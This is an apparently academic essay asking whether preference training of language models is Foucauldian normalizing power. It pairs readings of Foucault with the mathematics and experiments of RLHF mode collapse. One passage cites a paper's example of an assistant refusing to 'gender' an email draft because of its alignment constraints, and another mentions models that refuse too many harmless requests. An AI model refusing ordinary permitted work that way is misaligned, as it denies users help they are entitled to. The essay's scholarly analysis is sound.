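If the statistical reading is right, researchers can test the critics' claim. Rare answers should disappear first, and the remaining ones should lie closer to the middle of some identifiable population of raters or writers. One model could also normalize more than another. It is uncertain whether answers do move toward an average. In the blog post *Do LLMs normalise or idealise*, Jill Walker Rettberg explains that she had first applied "normalise" to image-recognition systems, which developers do not fine-tune in the way they do language models. She was responding to Ryan Heuser's study of machine-written poetry, which found that the poems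 were rigid in form to a degree that the training data could not fully explain.

Even if the answers do cluster around an average, the nurse experiment shows why low spread is a poor sign of power. The stories were most alike after "her partner", largely because the opening had settled the nurse's sex. Someone who asks for a story about a woman who marries a man, and gets one every time, has lost nothing. The stories varied most after "his partner", but that opening also produced the best evidence of a norm, because the model sometimes made the nurse female anyway. That evidence comes from changing one word and comparing the effects in each direction. Measuring spread in a single condition would not have revealed it.

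A deeper difficulty comes from Mader's own argument, which does not require a distribution around a norm to get narrower. Publishers of intelligence tests periodically rescale them so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so the spread of scores in the reference population cannot shrink. Schools can nevertheless use the scores to rank children and decide who needs correction. If this is normalizing power, it comes from the scale and its uses. Mader therefore gives critics a good reason to say that reward models normalize, but rather little reason to measure how much they do so by lost variety.

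She also does not think that a mean becomes the standard by itself. Discussing Foucault's 1978 lectures, she describes how health officials compare the curves for a disease across ages, districts and occupations, and then try to bring the worst of them into line with the general curve. Some distributions serve as norms because people judge them "more normal" or at least more advantageous. She accepts, however, that in the training of pupils, workers and soldiers, a prescribed model comes before any sorting into normal and abnormal. Foucault called this normation, and what a developer does in writing guidelines for raters before collecting any comparisons seems closer to this than to what the health officials do.

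*Normalization and Discipline*, Shelley Tremain's reference entry in disability studies, draws on Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) to list five operations of normalizing power: comparison, differentiation, hierarchy, homogeneity and exclusion. The norm may be an average, a minimum or an optimum. Narrower output is evidence only of homogeneity. Preference training arguably supplies the other four, since raters compare answers, the reward model separates and ranks them, and training makes the worst of them rare.

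Still, these operations apply to answers, whereas Foucault was describing what institutions do to people. A rejected answer can't feel ashamed, try harder or rebel, as a pupil who falls short of the norm can. To link a model's outputs to power over people, critics need to show that readers adopt the default as a standard for themselves, that others judge them by it, or that people lose something when stories leave them out. Rios-Sialer argues for the last of these, which is plausible, but the experiment measured the stories and not their effects on anyone.

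An earlier dispute in disability politics gives some idea of what such an argument would have to cover. In the late twentieth century, Wolf Wolfensberger led a movement called "normalization" to bring people with learning difficulties out of institutions and into socially valued roles. Tremain reports Chris Drinkwater's criticism that the movement did not examine what made a life "normal". Drinkwater's complaint was about who had to learn to behave "appropriately", and by whose standard, so a survey of whether these people's lives had become more or less varied would not have answered it.

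Rios-Sialer does not object to every loss of variety, and accepts that developers should drive the toxicity of answers toward zero, describing this as healthy. The same statistic falls when a model stops insulting people and when it stops writing about male nurses, so telling the two cases apart requires a judgment about the features. Rios-Sialer wants the affected communities to make that judgment, but acknowledges that minorities sometimes prefer not to be visible and that any formal definition of diversity may repeat the exclusions it should correct. The nurse experiment is a small example, because its four features have no place for a nurse who is neither a man nor a woman. A story about one would score zero for both male and female, the same as a story that never mentions the nurse's sex.

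## The view that a norm is a model to be matched, not an average

Mader accepts that schools, workshops and armies start from a prescribed model and only then sort people into normal and abnormal. Kelly thinks every norm Foucault criticized works this way. If Kelly is right, critics who accuse a developer of "normalizing" are objecting to a standard and to judging by it. They could make the same objection to an assistant whose answers varied widely.

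### Ranks at a military school

Foucault (1977) gives a good example of such judging in *Discipline and Punish*, first published in French in 1975. The École Militaire, a school for officers in eighteenth-century Paris, sorted its pupils by their moral qualities and behaviour, whatever their age or grade. Pupils wore epaulettes of silver if they were "very good", red silk and silver if good, red wool if mediocre and brown wool if bad. Each class also had its own punishments. The school could imprison a very good pupil, as the army might imprison a soldier, but it could also make a good one kneel and dress a mediocre one in sackcloth. For a time the school also had a "shameful" class, whose members always wore sackcloth and lived apart from the rest.

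Staff reported on the pupils at short intervals, so anyone could rise or fall. Foucault thought this sorted pupils by aptitude and conduct while also pressing all of them toward the same docility and attention to duty, "so that they might all be like one another".

Foucault wrote that normalizing power "imposes homogeneity; but it individualizes by making it possible to measure gaps". Because the staff held every pupil to the same standard, they could say exactly how far each differed from the others. Judging by their clothes, the pupils became more varied. The effective number of kinds of pupil is one if everyone wears the same uniform, but rises to five if there are five classes of equal size, each dressed differently.

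Disciplinary punishment also covers conduct that courts do not punish. A soldier who handled his rifle badly had broken no law, but the Prussian infantry regulations prescribed the "greatest severity" for him because he had failed to reach a required level. In the schools of Jean-Baptiste de La Salle, teachers used points to keep account of such failures. A pupil with a penance worth six points could cancel it with a privilege worth ten and keep the remaining four.

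Foucault said that disciplinary punishment serves to reduce gaps. A pupil who wrote an exercise carelessly had to write more, and if this always worked, pupils' performance would converge. This gives some support to critics who look for narrowing. But convergence would show how well the school succeeded, not whether it was normalizing. Prisons are a leading example of normalizing power in Foucault's work, even though, as Kelly points out, he thought they mainly produced repeat offenders.

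### Drill and smallpox

In a lecture of 25 January 1978, published in *Security, Territory, Population*, Foucault complained about the "unfortunate fate" of the word "normalization", which people by then applied to almost everything. He proposed to separate two procedures.

In Foucault's account, discipline breaks an activity into parts and looks for the best way to do each, such as the best movement for loading a rifle. It puts the parts in the best order, drills people in them, and divides those who can do what it requires from those who cannot. The norm is "an optimal model that is constructed in terms of a certain result". Because the model comes before anyone is classed as normal or abnormal, Foucault suggested calling the procedure "normation".

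Foucault used smallpox as his example of normalization in the strict sense, which starts from observed figures. In the eighteenth century a newborn had a two in three chance of catching the disease, and he gave its mortality rate for the whole population as 1 in 7.782. Doctors had thought of such a disease as belonging to a place, a climate or a way of life. The authorities had dealt with epidemics by treating the sick and separating them from the healthy.

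Inoculation, which spread in Europe from about 1720, gave healthy people a mild case of smallpox to protect them from a severe one. No medical theory of the time could explain why it worked, so its supporters relied largely on statistics to argue for it. They compared the risk of dying from inoculation with the risk of dying from smallpox, and could do so separately for each age, town and occupation.

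A death rate of 1 in 7.782 was "normal" in the sense that it was the rate to expect across the whole population. But each group also had its own normal rate. Children under three died much more often than others, and living in a town was more dangerous than living in the country. Preventive medicine tried to bring the highest of these rates down to the general one.

To take invented numbers, suppose young children make up a fifth of a district, and smallpox kills 30 in every 100 of them but only 10 in every 100 of everyone else. The general rate is then 14 in 100. If inoculation brings the children's rate down to 14, the general rate falls to 10.8, so the children's rate is above it again. Foucault noted that the average would change like this. The norm comes from the death rates and changes with them, whereas a drill manual stays the same however well the soldiers perform.

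Officials in this scheme manage death rates. They don't correct children for failing to be normal, and they don't need a model of an ideal two-year-old. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 deaths per 100 to 4, which is also a kind of narrowing, but it is between group averages. Researchers don't measure that when they draw sixteen answers to one prompt.

Foucault had introduced the contrast two weeks earlier with the example of theft. A law forbids theft and punishes thieves. Discipline adds surveillance beforehand and an attempt to reform the thief afterwards. Under what Foucault called a security apparatus, the authorities ask how much theft there usually is, what it costs, and whether suppressing more of it would cost more than it saved. They then settle on an average they consider optimal and "a bandwidth of the acceptable that must not be exceeded", and they tolerate the theft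 that falls within it.

Foucault warned against treating law, discipline and security as three successive ages. Each older technique survives inside the newer ones, and security measures require many laws and extensive surveillance. A practice can therefore involve security and still be disciplinary.

Preference training seems to have features of both procedures. Ouyang and colleagues first collected demonstrations of "the desired model behavior", which are a prescribed model in a very literal sense. They then trained a reward model on a record of what raters preferred, much as health officials took their norm from a record of deaths. The parallel with smallpox is imperfect because the officials studied the population they meant to change, while a developer studies raters' preferences and then changes a language model's answers.

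### Was the norm ever an average?

Kelly defines Foucault's norm as "a model of perfection that operates as a guide to action", and he infers that nobody ever matches one completely. Even with body temperature, hardly anyone is at exactly the normal 37°C, and those who are stay there only for a while. Doctors therefore work with a normal range. Kelly regards the range as a rule added to the norm, because a patient is either inside it or outside it.

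His best evidence is Foucault's definition of normation, which came at the end of the five years in which Foucault wrote explicitly about norms. Earlier texts support the same reading. In lectures from 1973, Foucault described a norm as a fictive image of society that gives people a model for their future, and in the next year's lectures he called the norm a "universal prescription".

Kelly disputes Mader's reading, observing that her main source, the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, never mentions a mean or an average and mentions statistics only once, pages away from any discussion of norms. Kelly thinks that when Foucault did discuss birth rates and the like, he was writing about biopower, which uses statistics even to pursue norms that are not statistical. Foucault's histories also deal mostly with the period before statisticians took up the word "normal".

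Mader can also point to two passages where averages appear in Foucault's account of discipline. Near the end of *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault describes a gradual scale running from crimes down to slight departures from "a rule, an average, a demand, a norm". In the pages on the École Militaire, he allows that a rule may work as a minimum, an average or an optimum. Neither passage equates averages with norms, since the first lists them separately and the second treats an average as one of several ways a rule may work. Neither fits easily with the view that Foucault's norm is always an ideal, or with the view that it is always a mean.

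The 1978 smallpox lecture is harder for Kelly to accommodate. He maintains that even there Foucault did not conceive of norms statistically. But Foucault said of normalization in the strict sense that "the normal comes first and the norm is deduced from it". Kelly replies that Foucault drew the distinction to keep the statistical sense apart from his own. That may well be the reason, but it still leaves some norms that come from statistics. A district can also match or beat the general death rate, which should be impossible if the norm is a model of perfection.

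Taylor (2009), in *Normativity and Normalization*, suggests a way to reconcile the texts. On this reading, officials study the various curves, establish an optimal one, and then apply it to the population as a standard it ought to meet. That fits Foucault's remark that the distributions chosen as norms are more normal than the others, "or at any rate more favorable". If fewer people died in the country than in towns, for example, the country's death rate became the norm. Officials found the possible norms in the statistics, but chose between them because they wanted people to live.

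Taylor's reading seems the best of the three. Foucault's norm always prescribes something, as Kelly says, but the prescription need not come before the data. This is enough to reject the idea that normalizing means pulling everything toward the middle of a curve.

The word "normation" is weak support for either side's argument. Kelly reports that Foucault used it twice, in this one lecture, and never again. Foucault also kept calling the disciplinary procedure "normalization" in the same lecture. Later commentators have given the term far more weight than he did. Kelly acknowledges that he tries to read Foucault's scattered remarks as consistently as possible and that other ways of reading them are legitimate, so some of the consistency he finds may come from his method.

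### Conformity without sameness

If a norm is a model to be matched, we can separate how close a set of cases comes to the norm from how much the cases vary. Suppose that *x* is a measurement of each case and *m* is the value that the norm prescribes. Then

average of (*x* − *m*)² = variance of *x* + (average of *x* − *m*)².

The left side is the average squared distance of the cases from the norm. On the right, the variance measures how much the cases differ from one another, and the other term measures how far their average is from the norm. Reducing either term alone can bring the cases closer to the norm.

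Five recruits might take 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 seconds to load a rifle when the drill manual's standard is 20. Their average is 40 and their variance is 50, so their mean squared distance from the standard is 50 + 20², or 450. After some weeks of drill, each is ten seconds faster. The variance is still 50, but the mean squared distance has fallen to 150. The recruits are much closer to the standard but differ from one another as much as before.

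If the recruits had not been drilled but had simply copied the one with the middle time, all five would have taken 40 seconds. Their times would no longer have varied, but the squared distance from the manual's standard would have fallen only from 450 to 400.

Rios-Sialer's measure of deviance uses distance from the language model's own average answer, so *m* in the same equation equals that average and the last term is always zero. The measure can detect a loss of variety, but it cannot show whether the answers have moved toward a standard that differs from the model's average.

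Variety can also fall without anyone having set a norm. Lowering the sampling temperature makes answers more uniform, even though nobody has judged one answer better than another. Conversely, guidelines might ask for fresh phrasing and several points of view, and varied answers would then conform to the norm. Anyone who measured only output diversity would be wrong in both cases about whether a norm was being followed.

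### Discipline, control or security

Several writers have applied Foucault's categories to language models, and they disagree about which category fits. In *Shaping Vectors*, Depaz likens benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, to the discipline Foucault described in schools, and reinforcement learning to what the philosopher Gilles Deleuze called control. Deleuze thought institutions such as schools and factories, which work like fixed moulds, were giving way to continual adjustment, like a mould that keeps changing shape.

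Depaz does argue for the comparison with schools. Benchmarks set a standard of correctness and allow different models to be compared and ranked, and developers have even given language models exams written for people, such as the bar exam. But a benchmark only measures a model, whereas in Foucault's schools examination and training were parts of one process. Depaz separates the two by putting the training of language models in a different category.

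The argument about reinforcement learning is weaker. It relies on feedback being repeated and possibly continuing after a model's release. But the person giving feedback in Depaz's example has already learned what to expect from an ideal answer, which fits Foucault's description of discipline. A reward model usually applies one standard throughout a training run, so it is closer to a fixed mould than a changing one. Deleuze's idea would fit better if the standard shifted from week to week with users' reactions. Depaz also describes reinforcement learning as "disciplining" a model at one point, so the division is not firm even within the article.

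*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) calls alignment a security apparatus "rather than a disciplinary mechanism". Fukui, a psychiatrist, ran 1,584 simulations in which groups of language-model agents interacted in 16 languages. In the first study, which used groups of ten, instructing more of the agents to behave in an aligned way lowered an index of collective pathology in English but raised it in Japanese. Fukui concludes that alignment moves risk to places where evaluators don't look.

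These experiments varied the instructions that agents received, not how developers had trained the underlying models. They are therefore poor evidence about whether preference training is disciplinary, and the case for calling it that has to rest on Fukui's conceptual argument. In that argument, alignment forbids particular outputs, but it also sets up a field of acceptable behaviour by telling a model to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", and manages how outputs are distributed across that field.

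Fukui describes discipline as specifying what is permitted and punishing deviation, but this is closer to what Foucault called law. Disciplinary norms can be broad and positive. The École Militaire, for example, wanted its pupils to be docile and attentive, and "helpful, harmless, and honest" looks like the same sort of ideal. The hidden harms do not settle the question either, because Foucault also held that prisons, which are disciplinary institutions, produce delinquents.

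To show that a developer runs a security apparatus, one would want evidence that the developer tracks the rate of bad answers, weighs the drawbacks of reducing that rate, and settles on a rate it can tolerate. For instance, a developer might accept one harmful answer in 100,000 because a stricter setting would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. Developers may well reason this way, but Fukui mostly assumes this rather than showing it.

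The label also varies between papers. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), a paper from the same month with the same main title but a different subtitle, calls alignment "pastoral power", Foucault's term for power that works through care for each person. Like Fukui, it denies that alignment is discipline, because alignment requires a language model to be the kind of entity that would not want to cause harm, instead of merely prohibiting harmful outputs. But a kind of entity that one ought to be is a prescribed model, so this reason supports the label "normation" at least as well as "pastoral power".

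By contrast, *ChatGPT towards AI subjectivity* treats value alignment as the problem of forming an ethical subject in a disciplinary setting, and argues that current systems lack the reflexivity a subject needs. If that is correct, any of these labels might accurately describe a developer's methods without showing how those methods affect the product's users.

Foucault thought that the forms of power he described coexist, so there may be no single right label for alignment. It is more useful to ask what evidence would justify each label.

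| Label | Source of the standard | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | a model that somebody sets in advance | guidelines that precede the ratings, and scores that follow the guidelines |
| Security | observed rates | a tolerated rate of bad answers, which the developer chose by weighing costs |
| Control | continual feedback | a standard that keeps shifting after release |

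Hristova and colleagues describe alignment as mechanisms that "impose a normative model of morality," which fits the first row. This is only a description, but it would be fairly easy to check, because an imposed model must have a source.

### Looking for the prescribed model

Critics who take a norm to be a model seem to have a theory that no measurement could refute, because they can explain an assistant's answers becoming more alike as conformity to the norm, and answers staying varied as graded differences that the norm produces. Kelly's account strengthens this worry, because he holds that norms are so nebulous, and everyone falls so far short of them, that people can use them to condemn any case. A critic could use the idea of a norm just as freely to call any pattern of answers normalized.

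I think this objection succeeds against critics who offer nothing but the answers as evidence.

 The better reply is to look for evidence about the standard itself, by asking whether there is a prescribed model and who sets it.

Suppose a developer keeps the same raters but rewrites their guidelines and retrains the assistant. If the answers follow the new guidelines, the raters were probably extending the developer's own view, one of the roles that Coyne distinguishes. If the answers change only when the developer hires different raters, the standard comes from the raters. If the assistant converges on the same answers regardless of the guidelines and raters, the narrowing probably has some other cause.

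The nurse stories show how the results might differ between features. Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always named the nurse Sarah, but probably no guideline called for that name and raters didn't care about it. Unless someone finds evidence of either, that uniformity is not normation. The nurse's sex is a more open question, because raters could have found a story about a woman more natural without being told to.

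Kelly notes that Foucault never required norms to be explicit, so the lack of a document would not prove that there was no norm. But to avoid the original objection, critics who propose an unwritten norm need to describe it before they look at the answers, and precisely enough that some answers would count as closer to it than others.

Knowing who set the standard also helps identify who is responsible for it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that will not "gender" an email draft because its alignment forbids it, and so imposes other people's values on the user. If this is coercion, the main coercer is whoever defined the constraint, and the AI is only the means. The paper claims only that such coercion is possible in principle. Whether it occurs also depends on background conditions, presumably including people's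 alternatives. Someone who can switch to an assistant with different standards has a weaker complaint than someone whose employer permits only one assistant.

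## The view that the narrowing is a side effect of optimization

If no guideline or rater called for Claude 3.5 Haiku to name so many nurses Sarah, the repetition needs another explanation. Several groups of engineers argue that the usual training objective itself favours concentrating on the best-scoring answers, whatever the scores measure. If they are right, a developer with no views about nurses' names could still end up with a model that uses only one.

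### Where training would end

RLHF rewards a language model for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for moving away from the starting model, which engineers call the reference model. For a given prompt, let *q*(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* under the reference model, *p*(*y*) its probability under the trained model, and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

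Σ *p*(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))].

The first part is the average reward. The rest is a penalty equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is zero when the two agree and grows as the trained model moves away from the reference.

A larger β means a stronger penalty here, but some papers define β differently. Dierking and colleagues use β for the reciprocal, so a β of 10 in their paper is 0.1 in this notation.

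The best possible *p* has an exact formula:

*p*\*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

Each answer's probability is its reference probability times e^(*r*(*y*)/β), and dividing by the total, *Z*, makes the probabilities add up to one. An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log(*p*\*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + β log *Z*. If we put this into the sum that training maximizes, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

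β log *Z* − β Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*p*\*(*y*)).

The first term does not depend on *p*. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between *p* and *p*\*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The optimal model therefore matches *p*\* exactly, and DPO has the same optimum.

*Z* drops out when we compare two answers:

*p*\*(A)/*p*\*(B) = *q*(A)/*q*(B) × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β).

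Suppose that raters prefer A to B 60 to 40, and that the reference model gives each answer half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is ln(60/40), or ln 1.5. If β is 1, the ratio of A to B is 1.5, and the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference for it. If β is 0.1 and the raters' preferences stay the same, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

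In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved the general result that if a share *s* of raters prefers an answer, its trained probability is proportional to its reference probability times *s*^(1/β). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises *s* to a power between 10 and 100. With a β of 0.1, an 80% majority among raters becomes a 99.9999% probability in the trained model.

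They add that the model would choose one of two synonyms nearly every time, even for someone with no strong preference between them. This takes only a very slight preference. If raters split 51 to 49 and β is 0.01, the favoured word appears about 98% of the time. An exact tie is the exception, because it leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged.

These figures describe the result of perfect optimization, which actual training runs usually don't reach. They also depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer who rescales the rewards therefore can't infer the amount of concentration from β alone.

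### Is the penalty to blame?

A common explanation of mode collapse, found in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), is that training usually uses the "reverse" form of the KL divergence, which makes a model settle on one cluster of good answers, whereas the "forward" form would make it cover them all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit their target. For example, a single bell curve cannot match a distribution with two peaks, so it has to cover one peak or spread over both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks if the target has two.

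The penalty for departing from the original model often doesn't preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely. They call the loss of diversity "a natural consequence of the RL objective as currently defined". More computing power or better data would not prevent it, because a collapsed model is a correct solution to that objective.

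*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws an apparently opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because it keeps the probability of every answer the reference model could give above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be too small to matter in practice. In the 60/40 example with a β of 0.01, the model would give answer B about once in 400 million billion attempts.

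Slocum and colleagues still blame the penalty, even though weakening it makes the concentration worse, because it has two effects that are both controlled by one number, β. It encourages the model to spread its answers out, and it encourages answers that were likely under the reference model. A developer who raises β to 1 to preserve the raters' proportions therefore also ties the model more tightly to the reference model and its faults.

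They gave each job its own setting and tested the result on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. After ordinary DPO, the model's two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative tended to repeat the doctor's name, the doctor's gender and the family relationship. The new method varied these more and harmed the prose less than raising the sampling temperature did. Quality still fell when they increased variety far enough, and the best results came from settings short of full proportionality.

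The formula does not explain all of the narrowing. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. Under the formula, equal rewards should leave the two digits in their original proportions. Yet across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single digit, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. These runs narrowed the output more than the formula predicts, unless the starting model almost never chose 2.

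In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation based on how the model changes during training. Each step reinforces an answer in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose a model gives one right answer 50% of the time, another right answer 30% and wrong answers 20%, and that right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.2. The first right answer therefore has an update signal of 0.10 and the second 0.06, so the first answer's lead grows simply because it was already more common.

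Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, with or without a KL penalty. That seems too strong, since a penalty changes the objective and gives it a different end point. Their argument is still a plausible explanation of why actual runs overshoot, especially when the penalty is weak.

### When the reference model is already lopsided

The examples so far assumed that the reference model gives both answers equally often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly and β is 1, the trained model's preferences are the product of the raters' preferences and the reference model's. If the reference model almost never gives one of the answers, the preferences of people who favor that answer have almost no effect on the trained model. Xiao and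 colleagues call this "preference collapse".

The table shows how often the trained model gives A when raters prefer A 60 to 40, first with a reference model that gives A half the time and then with one that gives A 10% of the time.

| β | Reference model gives A 50% of the time | Reference model gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

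With the lopsided reference model and a β of 1, the model gives B 86% of the time, although most raters prefer A. Lowering β to 0.1 makes A the more common answer. β can therefore affect which answer dominates as well as how strongly. GX-Chen and colleagues describe it as a choice between answers that score well and answers that were already common.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are this lopsided by drawing two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because an answer becomes less probable as it gets longer.

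This makes the finding weaker evidence about minority opinions than the name "preference collapse" suggests. There may be thousands of ways to argue for closing a street to cars, each very improbable as an exact string of words. The opinion can still be common even if one string that expresses it is a million times less likely than some other string. Measuring how common it is would require adding up the probabilities of all the answers that express it.

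Xiao and colleagues' fix removes the reference model from the training target, so that the trained model favors answers in the same proportions as the raters do. The first version made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text, because the reward model had not been trained to score gibberish. A revised version applies the matching only to answers that the reference model gives with at least a certain probability. On Llama-2-7B with a β of 1, the revised version reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

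But the entropy of the answers, used to measure their diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79. The model reflected the raters' disagreements more accurately while its answers became less varied. Developers may therefore need different fixes for representing people's preferences and for increasing variety.

### Variety that was worth losing

Part of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, such as incorrect values for seven times eight, and losing those harms no one. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore measured the variety among answers good enough to use.

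The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified a program's input but not what the program should do with it. A program counted as working if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two working programs counted as different if they produced different outputs for at least one of those inputs, however similar their code looked. The researchers compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions of them after supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning.

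Preference-trained models often looked less diverse when diversity was measured without regard to quality. When the measure took quality into account, they were more diverse than the base models and the models with supervised fine-tuning alone, because many more of their programs worked. Among working programs only, however, the preference-trained models' programs were less varied.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, and the 20 that run do 18 different things. After preference training, 80 out of 100 run, and they do 40 different things. The trained model's working programs repeat each other more, but they still give a programmer more ideas to choose from.

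Shypula and colleagues also found greater effective diversity in creative writing, using 100 story prompts. This result is less secure than the one for programs, which can be tested by running them, because a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the quality of the stories. If GPT-4.1 mini favours the same kinds of story that preference training does, it will give lower scores to the unconventional stories whose disappearance critics regret, and the measure will miss that loss.

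Variety can also move from across answers to within each one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) studied earlier models and found that aligned ones tend to combine in one longer answer the information a base model spreads over several. A base model asked about closing the main street might mention only pedestrians' safety, shops, or residents who cannot walk far in any one answer. An assistant might mention all three every time. Its answers would then be nearly identical, but each would tell the reader more. Similar answers therefore do not necessarily show a narrow range of views. Still, if every longer answer recommends closure, the model no longer offers the opposing conclusion, even though it mentions reasons for it.

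Even variety among good answers can make a model perform worse. In Slocum and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium ones. The more varied model did better only on the hardest, and only with many attempts at each. For a single attempt at an easy problem, it makes sense to use the method most likely to work.

### Does a technical cause rule out a political reading?

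None of these engineering papers argues against Foucault, but a reader could easily conclude from them that a theory of power adds nothing to the explanation. The same collapse occurs where there is no social norm to enforce. Sinha and colleagues found it on a grid with several equally good regions, where ordinary training settled on one. GX-Chen and colleagues treat it as a problem for models that design drug molecules. One mechanism might therefore explain both these cases and the nurses called Sarah. GX-Chen and colleagues can also repair the collapse with a few lines of code, so critics would appear to have mistaken a fault in the training objective for a feature of society.

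The conclusion does not follow, because the formula explains how strongly answers concentrate but not which ones they concentrate on. If the raters in the first example had preferred B 60 to 40, the mathematics would be the same and the model would give B 98% of the time. Which region wins doesn't matter on a grid, but to take Kouros's concern, it does matter whether an assistant treats unemployment as a fault in the applicant's CV, which depends on the reward.

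A procedure can enforce a standard that nobody intended. An employer with time to interview only one applicant for each job might pick whoever scores highest on a test. The employer has nothing against the other applicants, and the shortage of time fully explains why so few people get an interview. But the test still determines who gets hired, so the applicants can reasonably ask who chose it.

Pooling the raters' judgments is also open to question. A 60/40 split might arise because 60 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the rest B, or because everybody leans slightly toward A and chooses it six times in ten. Pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, much as Quetelet's table of chest measurements could have come from measuring one soldier many times or thousands of soldiers once. Turning 60% into 98% is an improvement if the raters are all trying to identify the correct answer to a sum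 and make random mistakes, but if they disagree about what a good answer is, it nearly eliminates the answer that two fifths of them prefer.

Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset Slocum and colleagues used. Researchers attribute much of this disagreement to noise, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that favouring the majority can then help in the way a majority vote does. But the objective cannot distinguish noise from real differences in the raters' preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that standard methods assume a single preference model although users' preferences differ, so it is unclear whether the methods satisfy users even on average.

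The proposed repairs give different results in the 60/40 example, which makes the choice easier to see. The results in the table are for an even reference model and, where β matters, a β of 0.1.

| Training objective | How often the model gives A | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| usual objective | 98% | how strong to make the penalty |
| Slocum and colleagues, at full proportionality | 60% | that answers should match the raters' proportions |
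| GX-Chen and colleagues, if both answers pass | 50% | how high a reward counts as good |
| GX-Chen and colleagues, if only A passes | 98% | how high a reward counts as good |
| Sinha and colleagues | 58% if B's reward is 1, 51% if it is 10 | where to set the zero point of the rewards |
| Dierking and colleagues | whatever the developer specifies | how often each perspective should appear |

The Sinha row looks strange because Sinha's method makes an answer's share proportional to its reward. Bradley-Terry comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward changes the shares even though the raters' preferences stay the same. None of these corrections is neutral between the raters, and someone has to decide whether a minority of 40% should get 2%, 40% or half of the answers. Dierking and colleagues are the most open about this choice. Their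 method requires the developer to specify a target distribution of perspectives, then maximizes reward while keeping the model close to that target.

This reply shows that a technical cause does not rule out a political reading, but it does not establish that reading. The dominance of the name Sarah may really be a by-product of optimization. If raters even slightly prefer familiar text, a small β could make a common name almost the only one the model gives to nurses, even if nobody thinks nurses ought to be called Sarah.

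The formula is also a reason not to use lost variety as a measure of normalizing power. Two developers could hire the same raters, give them the same guidelines and train the same reward model, then choose a β of 1 and a β of 0.1. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the first assistant would give the majority's answer 60% of the time and the second 98%. People who prefer B would have more reason to complain about the second assistant, but both developers would have applied the same standard, and no one could tell from the difference in variety who set it.

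## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

The formula for the best-scoring model describes what perfect optimization would produce. Real training falls short of that in some respects and overshoots it in others, so researchers can learn how much variety models lose only by measuring it. The loss they measure depends heavily on which two models they compare.

### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

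Later papers usually cite the comparison by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, and another had RLHF afterward as well. For each of 500 posts, they generated 16 summaries with each version, then measured how much the summaries differed in wording and meaning and how much they contradicted one another.

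After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning but contradicted one another about as much as before. Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one from each, and found that these varied slightly less after RLHF. This suggests that the model had drifted toward one way of writing, whatever the post was about. Using the reward model only to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned version did not reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain the drop.

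Two of their results don't fit a simple account of how preference training reduces variety. They found no meaningful difference between the versions on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better than long ones. They also found that summaries of the same post became even less varied when they strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, although the formula implies the opposite.

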